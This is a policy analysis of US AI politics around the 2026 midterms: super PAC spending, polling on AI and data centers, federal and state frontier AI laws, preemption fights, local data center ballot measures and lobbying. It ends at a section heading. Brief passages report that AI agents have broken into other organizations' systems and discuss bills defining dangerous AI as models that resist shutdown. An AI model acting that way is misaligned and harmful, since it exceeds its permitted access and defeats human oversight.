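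Bores lost anyway. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher, who had been the favorite, had 39%. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had endorsed Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million on his campaign.

Leading the Future defeated its target but did not gain a friendlier vote in Congress. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he promised the AI companies that he would not take his "cues from either of you".

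The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with bringing Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Public First's millions or months of ordinary campaigning could also explain the rise.

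It is harder to tell whether the attack deterred anyone else. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had openly criticized AI super PACs, won his primary for the Utah state senate on the day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a seat in the US House in November. Evidently neither was deterred, but both already cared about AI. A super PAC is more likely to deter legislators with only a mild interest in the subject, and nobody outside their offices would know if they decided not to write a bill.

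Leading the Future lost some support over the race. Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he abandoned a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only well-known Democratic donor to the network, said in October that he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First had more success in San Francisco, where it gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator who won his race for the House. Wiener had written several AI bills that became law, as well as an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He was already well known, so he might have won without the money. In that case, Public First mainly strengthened its relationship with someone who already agreed with it.

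### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85%), and Public First's won 10 of 17 (59%). But many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, where its money made little difference. The totals in this table are real, but the split is invented.

| | Safe seats won | Close seats won | All seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 39 of 40 (98%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
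| Public First | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Here Public First does better in both safe and close races but worse overall, because it entered more of the close ones. This is Simpson's paradox, which Enns also found in Gilens's data on income groups.

It makes more sense to compare each network's wins with the number its candidates could have expected without its help. Suppose that, before either network spent anything, forecasters gave every candidate in a safe seat a 98% chance of winning and every candidate in a close seat a 50% chance. Leading the Future's candidates should then have won about 43 races (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5) and Public First's about 11. With 41 and 10 wins, both would have fallen slightly short, so there would be no sign that the money helped.

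Even this comparison could be unfair. In a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere, a network that supported more Republicans would look worse however good its advertisements were. Money also goes to candidates who are in trouble. The super PACs spent heavily on Graham because her seat was in danger, so her defeat doesn't show that their spending hurt her. A count of supported candidates also leaves out Leading the Future's most expensive race, where it spent to defeat Bores.

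A fair test would compare funded candidates with similar candidates who got nothing. A network could list 40 close races it wanted to enter and draw lots for the 20 it would pay for. If results typically differ from the forecast by 4 percentage points of the vote, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of

4 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.3 points

An effect of less than about 2.5 points could therefore easily be due to chance, and the real effect of advertising is probably smaller than that, so the test would need many more races or several elections. Donors are also unlikely to let a lottery decide which of their favorite candidates they support.

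There is good evidence that campaign spending can't prevent a party from losing in a bad year. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

### Whether AI moved votes

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called the issue a major factor, for a total of 56%, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering AI and data centers, but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes it as covering "AI data centers". If Reason's description is right, the poll is even weaker evidence of how voters feel about AGI.

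CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. This may not be independent confirmation. The research company SSRS ran the exit polls for a consortium of large media organizations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026), so networks in the consortium could have reported the same interviews.

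Nearly nine in ten voters also called the cost of living crucial or a major factor. AI looks much less important in polls that make people choose between issues. Reason cites one such poll, which NBC conducted in October. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports another, which the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan conducted after the election. Rogelberg cites a ranking by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic analyst David Shor.

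| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much the issue weighed in the vote | 56% crucial or major |
| NBC poll, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers |
| Buchanan's survey, after the election | What drove people's vote | 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| Blue Rose Research, by June 2026 | The importance of 39 issues | 29th, after the biggest rise of any issue |

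These results are compatible. A voter who was angry mainly about prices but also about a data center that might raise their electricity bill would count towards the 56% but not the 3%.

Polls also differ on whether AI does harm. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. CBS reported only that most voters thought so, and in the October ABC poll, 57% of adults called AI bad for society. The gap may exist partly because voters differ from adults in general, and partly because "will harm" refers to the future and "is bad" to the present. Pollsters also adjust exit polls as officials count more votes, so reports of the same poll can differ slightly.

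The best evidence that data centers changed votes comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults (Talking Points Memo, 2026). Among people who opposed a data center in their community, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Party loyalty alone could produce much of that gap, since 76% of Democrats opposed data centers, compared with 52% of Republicans. In a sample with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, where everyone with a party voted for it and independents split evenly, opponents would favor Democrats by about 12 points even if data centers had changed nobody's vote.

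The researchers therefore controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, and opponents of data centers were still more likely to support Democrats. But people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may have turned against data centers because he praised them. The survey also measured voting intentions, months before people voted. Only 13% of respondents expressed distrust of AI or its industry when asked why they opposed data centers, while 28% mentioned the environment.

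The national swing was also much too large for AI to explain. For Graham to lose, the margin in South Carolina had to move by more than 18 points from Trump's in 2024. If 3% of voters cared most about data centers, and all of them had switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would have moved by only 6 points. CBS News (2026) attributes the result to inflation, other economic problems, and Trump's tariffs, immigration enforcement and war with Iran. The president's party has also lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War.

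Reason argues that data centers did matter, but it notes that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that the issue no longer set candidates apart, because Republicans such as Texas governor Greg Abbott had turned against data centers too. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the message. In local ballot measures, where voters could separate the issue from party, they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 cases.

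AI may have decided a few close races, but Democrats would almost certainly have won the House without it. Politicians may act as if it mattered more. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, called the result an early tremor of a "much bigger AI earthquake". Buchanan's respondents put AI last among their reasons for voting, but they named AI companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on.

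### What the new majorities can do

With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Every Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Democrats could pass some tax and spending measures with a simple Senate majority through the budget reconciliation procedure, but Trump could veto those too.

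The same arithmetic helps anyone who wants to block a bill. Forty-one senators can sustain a filibuster, and Republicans have 44. A presidential veto stands if 34 senators or 146 House members support it. Leading the Future's many allies in safe seats could therefore be useful even without a majority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

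However, candidates' gratitude for campaign spending does not reliably secure those votes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, wants federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money.

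Fear of voters may also be the Democrats' best hope of winning over four Republican senators. National Law Review (2026) cites an October poll in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and suggests the defeat could make Republicans reconsider. Senators who face voters in 2028 have the most reason to reconsider.

From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents without passing any law. The law firm Jones Walker expects them to examine the voluntary review of frontier models, so the public may learn whether the review works. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies could ignore that request, but a subpoena is legally binding. If a company defied one, the House could hold it in contempt, though Trump's Justice Department would decide whether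 to prosecute. A company might comply anyway to avoid the publicity.

Congress can also use the budget. It could fund more technical staff at the center that tests frontier models, or bar the administration from spending money to sue states over their AI laws. Spending bills, like other bills, usually face the filibuster and can be vetoed, but parts of the government close if they don't pass, so Trump has more reason to bargain over them than over a separate AI bill.

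The Senate confirms senior officials by a simple majority, so Democrats can reject Trump's nominees without Republican votes. Rejecting nominees could affect agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had only two members in August 2026, but would not reverse the policies those two had already adopted. Trump can also leave posts empty or, in many agencies, appoint acting officials.

Democrats have not settled who will lead this work. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI by October, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has leaders from both parties. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or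 is compromised.

### The main federal proposals

Crowell & Moring lists most of the proposals in this table. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports and outside audits; let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June; Trahan is rewriting it without Obernolte's agreement so far |
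| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies able to shut down their systems; let Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
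| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents | Not enacted |
| CLAIM Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make developers liable if their AI does harm in ways that would be illegal for a person | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Create a government-led process to test and verify models | Part of a framework Warner published in July |
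| Cantwell framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Set enforceable safety standards; require independent audits before release | Published as six principles |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Develop federal standards for using AI agents securely | Before the outgoing Congress |

Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiener will arrive with his own plans, including independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them and protection for whistleblowers.

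The FRONTIER Act has perhaps the best chance of passing of any broad safety bill, because it began with sponsors from both parties. Trahan's new version adds audits for AI that helps build its successors, and would leave stricter state laws in force. These changes may please Democrats, but she could lose Obernolte's support over them, and the bill will need Republican votes in the Senate. The bill would also give the Commerce Department a statutory test for emergency orders, which the department lacked when it forced Fable 5 offline.

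The Sanders and Casar bill is much less likely to pass, and its effect would depend on how officials interpret its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. METR credits Anthropic's models with most of the company's recent acceleration, and AI agents from several developers have broken into other organizations' systems. Some existing models would therefore already count as superintelligent if meeting one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer might avoid the ban by making sure it could always switch the model off.

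## State laws and local votes

Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier developers, but California, New York and Illinois have. Many towns have voted to keep out the data centers where companies train and run their models, though towns can't tell a company how to test those models. A company has trouble escaping state safety laws because they apply wherever it has customers, but it can often avoid a local limit on data centers by building somewhere else.

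### Why companies obey a state

The three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that these states have about 20% of the US population and, by lawmakers' estimate, roughly 40% of the US AI market.

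Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from American customers. If 40% of that comes from the three states, leaving them would cost $8 billion a year, while safety plans, incident reports and auditors might cost $50 million. The lawmakers have a reason to prefer a high estimate of the states' share. But even if the share were only 5%, leaving would cost $1 billion a year, and the developer would stay.

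An AI company could follow different rules in different states, but there is little point when it sells the same model everywhere and a safety plan on its website is public in every state. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

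### How the frontier laws took shape

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required much more than any state does now. The bill, which Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, pay for outside audits every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

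OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Critics said it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the threat of perjury charges, and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even if people used them for harmless tasks, but left out smaller models that might be dangerous.

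Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to report serious incidents, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It leaves out the vetoed bill's duty of care and shutdown requirement, as well as the outside audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but industry groups still opposed it, and OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

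New York's RAISE Act went through similar bargaining after the legislature passed it. The bill passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She negotiated a version much closer to California's law and signed it in December. The new version dropped the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's.

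Illinois' SB 315 included the annual audits that California had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Legislators kept the audits but clarified who could carry them out and how to protect confidential information, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. They also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the law. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

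| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | At most one | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

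New York's entry for audits is vague because accounts differ. WTOP says the state's law requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. Mondaq calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind, which suggests that New York has no comparable one.

OpenAI fought SB 1047 but endorsed SB 315 two years later, probably in part because legislators were asking for less. A $3 million fine is 0.015% of $20 billion in sales, so the fine alone would hardly deter a large developer. Bad publicity and whistleblowers may deter it more. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the Illinois law, told WTOP that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, even if the plan leaves a model risky.

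The audits could still reveal a good deal. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors get the unredacted documents they need, and a developer can't tie their pay to what they find. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California has a similar rule. State officials may therefore learn about dangerous models before their release, though they must keep the reports confidential. The Illinois bill defines a catastrophic risk much as Anthropic's draft bill does. Its damage threshold is $1 billion, not the $1 million that WTOP reports.

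### Colorado's retreat

Colorado had passed a different kind of law in May 2024. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* calls it the first comprehensive AI law in the country. It covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or a place at school. It required both the developers of these systems and the businesses that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Business groups objected, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it. Legislators postponed the law until June 2026.

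Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then went to court over the law. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Colorado had been trying to soften the law since before the lawsuits began, though the lawsuits may have sped up the process. The law affected employers, banks and insurers throughout the state, so it had many more potential opponents than a law about a handful of frontier developers. Colorado's retreat is therefore weak evidence that the frontier laws will also be softened.

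### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz led the push for this moratorium in the Senate, where a revised version tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote made opposition look firmer than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it, which left the moratorium with no chance of passing. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Many of the 99 senators who voted this way did not object to national AI rules, but did not want to cancel state laws on subjects such as child safety without replacing them. In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute summed up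 the main objection as "you can't preempt something with nothing". Removing the provision also didn't stop anyone from proposing another, and AI companies still wanted a single set of rules. By September Cruz was saying the idea was "not at all dead", according to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025).

Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump called for this on 18 November, and House majority leader Steve Scalise said the party was considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). But preemption had opponents in both parties and among parents' groups and social conservatives, and the final bill did not include it.

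Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. The order also called for a proposal for a national law.

An executive order can't cancel a state law, which stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a judge blocks it. The Justice Department can argue in court that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, even when Congress hasn't legislated on the subject. But the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, although most of the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. States can also challenge the broadband penalty,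 because Congress decides what conditions come with federal money.

An order can still change what state legislators do. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's "unfixable" AI transparency bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Illinois passed its law that spring despite the order. The outcomes may have differed because Republicans in Utah had more reason to listen to Trump than Democrats in Illinois did, but two cases are too few to be sure.

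The administration proposed a national law on 20 March. It would have barred states from regulating AI development and from holding developers liable when other people misuse their models, according to Nelson Mullins' *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework*. States would have kept their laws on child safety, fraud and consumer protection. The two categories are hard to separate. For example, requiring a company to test its hiring software for bias regulates how the company develops the software but also protects applicants.

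On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The argument, which Order 14365 had suggested, is that federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a developer can't obey both laws if a state makes it alter truthful answers. The commission used Colorado's law as an example, although Colorado had replaced it seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Even a final statement would only explain how the commission reads the law, and judges could disagree.

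### Whether the FRONTIER Act sets a floor or a ceiling

Meanwhile, supporters of preemption in Congress had begun offering federal rules in return. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. Large developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze, and he later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

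The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of the version introduced in July would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the federal government would take over the subjects those laws cover. States could then not go beyond the federal rules in those areas, though they could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

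The outline Trahan published on 19 November would make the federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. The full text had not been published by the end of the month. Much will depend on how the text defines "more protective". Suppose the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and required yearly audits, while a state gave them 24 hours and required no audits. If courts compared the rules one by one, developers would have to report within 24 hours and pay for yearly audits. If courts compared the laws as a whole, someone would have to decide whether faster reports were more protective than audits.

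Industry groups would gain much less from a floor, because states could keep adding to it. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He argued that conflicting rules would be hardest on small businesses. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but around $561 billion of this is tax revenue CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Schruers's argument is stronger for laws that contradict each other than for the three frontier laws, which are similar enough for OpenAI to meet them with one framework.

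A strong federal law might not need to override the Illinois bill, which lets developers comply by meeting federal rules if those rules are at least as strict on reporting and include equivalent audits. Developers could then follow one set of rules in practice without weakening the state's protections.

In the new Congress, a federal ceiling would need votes from Democrats who want to protect state laws, and a federal floor would need votes from Republican senators and Trump's signature. If neither passes, states will keep setting the rules. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, so more states may copy the frontier laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

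None of these federal proposals would take away local control over data centers. Trump's order told officials to leave state laws on data center infrastructure out of their proposal, and the March framework left zoning to the states, as Lennett (2026) points out in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

### What towns voted for in November 2026

Localities in ten states held 41 votes on data centers on 3 November, and 40 of them went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Talking Points Memo incorrectly reported that voters had passed 40 restrictions.

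| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some data centers, usually large ones | 12 | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Approved |
| Add zoning rules, a public vote or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| State opposition, with no legal effect | 2 | Approved |
| State support, with no legal effect | 7 | Defeated |
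| Rezone land, allow data centers on it or keep an agreement with a developer | 6 | Defeated |
| Add a review of industrial projects | 1 | Defeated |

The last row is Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the industry won. Nine of the industry's 40 defeats were in advisory votes. Other counts are higher. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts 47 measures, which may include six local votes from earlier in the year.

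Ohio had 21 local measures on data centers, not the statewide ban that Talking Points Memo reports. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 15 restrictions that passed and six pro-industry measures that failed, which matches Bonatesta's figures. WVXU's vote shares predate certification, which counties had to complete by 24 November, but most margins were too large for late-counted ballots to change the outcome. The closest vote was in Sprigg Township, where a zoning review passed with 53%.

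A statewide ban could still reach voters in 2027. Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. In mid-November it had around 150,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). It needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last election for governor, which will probably be over 459,000 because turnout was unusually high.

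The most common limit in the local measures was also 25 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus needs 40 times as much power, so the limit excludes the largest AI sites but allows an ordinary data center. Kansas had some of the strictest proposals. One bans for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

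Voters in Piqua, Ohio, passed a ban on data centers and recalled three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta. The ban may come too late to stop that project, since state law often protects projects that are already approved. But the recall may lead some officials in towns without a ban to turn developers away before anyone starts a petition.

These results are a poor guide to national opinion. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures, 31 of them put on the ballot by citizens' petitions, and people organize petitions where opposition is already strong. Slade and colleagues count only about 266,000 votes nationwide on the local measures.

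### The governor's race in Texas

Texas could affect far more capacity than any of these towns. It has over 400 data centers, and by August its growth had overtaken Virginia's. That month Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, paused new data center connections to the grid during an energy audit, although he had earlier encouraged companies to come. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, the first Democrat to win the office in more than three decades. She had promised an immediate moratorium on approving and building data centers. She also wants to end the industry's tax breaks and make developers pay the full cost of their electricity, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

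Hinojosa may struggle to keep her main promise. A ban on construction would probably need a law, and Bonatesta does not list the Texas Senate among the chambers changing hands. She can appoint members of the commission that oversees the grid, but the Senate has to confirm them. Extending Abbott's pause looks easier, since he started it without a new law. Wealthy companies might still get around a pause on grid connections by building their own gas plants, though this could take longer and cost more.

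Her victory is also weak evidence of how much the choice of governor mattered, because Abbott had stopped new connections before he lost. Either winner would have taken office with restrictions in place.

### Whether local limits slow AGI

Town bans have delayed very little construction so far. More than 300 local bans nationwide have held up three projects with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online by 2027. Goldman Sachs, however, warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity, as International Business Times Australia reports. That would presumably require whole states to adopt moratoria, and affected projects may only be delayed.

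The two percentages can be turned into rough delays. Suppose total capacity would double every year without any restrictions, so that half the capacity at the end of a year is new. If restrictions prevent a share s of the new capacity, the total is 1 − s/2 of what it would have been. With capacity still doubling every year after that, it reaches the original level late by

delay in years = log₂(1 / (1 − s/2))

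The delay is about two weeks if s is 6% and a little over four months if s is 45%. The doubling time is invented, and the delay would grow if the restrictions lasted several years.

Frontier training would probably be delayed less than data centers as a whole. A developer that expects AGI to be enormously valuable can outbid most other customers for the remaining data center space. It can also spread its work over more sites, although many small sites are harder to run as one system than a single large one. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt sites face delays, and some of the smaller projects would fit under a 25-megawatt limit.

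Restrictions also help companies that already have land, permits and electricity. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, existing data centers are likely to face less competition and may charge higher rents. A developer that secured its sites early might therefore increase its lead over rivals even if everyone's costs rose.

Some data center construction may move abroad. The Cato Institute fears that American communities will lose investment, and it mentions Google's $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia and Musk's renewed talk of putting data centers in space. It has no evidence that local opposition caused either plan. Google builds in many countries for ordinary commercial reasons, and nobody has yet put a frontier training site in orbit.

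Moving a project abroad also gives the federal government more control over it than over one in Ohio. Developers need American chips wherever they build, and the Commerce Department can restrict sales to buyers abroad. On 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies, including the data center company Megaspeed, to its Entity List of foreign buyers that face export restrictions, as Lau and colleagues report. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers overseas, according to Talking Points Memo. A developer that trained its models in Malaysia would also still have to follow the Illinois law if it wanted customers in Illinois.

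## Lobbying and personal access to decision-makers

Commerce Department officials decide who gets an export license, usually in private and without the kind of vote a township can hold to keep out a data center. Companies can make their case to those officials or to the president, as Nvidia did very successfully in 2025. By December 2026, after a scandal had kept Nvidia in the headlines for weeks, Congress was close to restricting its sales by law.

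### What companies do and what governments fear

Companies influence policy partly by hiring lobbyists, supplying information, recruiting former officials, and sending their chief executives to meet the president.

Companies also have influence without lobbying, which political scientists call structural power. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments depend on companies for jobs and investment but can't order them to provide either. Officials who want a growing economy therefore try to keep companies content.

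With AI, officials may fear losing investment, growth, high stock prices or the American lead over China. Trump sees the industry as an engine for the stock market, according to AP. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. Economists often estimate that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. If Americans had owned all of Nvidia and its value had not recovered, they would have spent about $30 billion less a year, roughly 0.1% of the country's output. The economy could absorb that, but a president who judges himself by the stock market would still want to prevent it.

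A company has less structural power when it can't take its business elsewhere. In a 2014 article, Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared how Britain and the United States rescued their banks in 2008. HSBC could refuse to join the British scheme because it earned most of its money abroad. Healthy American banks accepted public capital they didn't want because they depended on the American market and its regulators. Frontier developers resemble the American banks, since they need American chips and customers.

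Companies can influence officials by warning that regulation would help China, even if no company could leave the country. A rule that slows American developers may let Chinese ones catch up, wherever the Americans are based. Officials can rarely check such a warning themselves, so a company can use it to add to its structural power.

### Why quiet issues favor business

For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about takeovers, and managers largely got the rules they wanted. They knew the subject better than anyone in government, and they often helped write the rules in small working groups that journalists ignored. Voters cared much more about executive pay, where managers had less control over the outcome. Once an issue is prominent, politicians have a reason to learn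 about it and can win votes by standing up to business.

Culpepper's theory predicts that AI companies will do best on technical questions, such as how powerful a chip must be before it needs a license, and worst on data centers. It also predicts that they will lose influence after an accident or scandal, even if their arguments are as good as before, and regain some of it when officials work out the details of a new law and the public has stopped paying attention.

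On AI, unlike on corporate takeovers, the companies disagree. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia has fought them, so a decision made with little public attention favors the company that officials listen to. Some company leaders have also drawn more attention to AI by warning about it publicly.

### What lobbying records show

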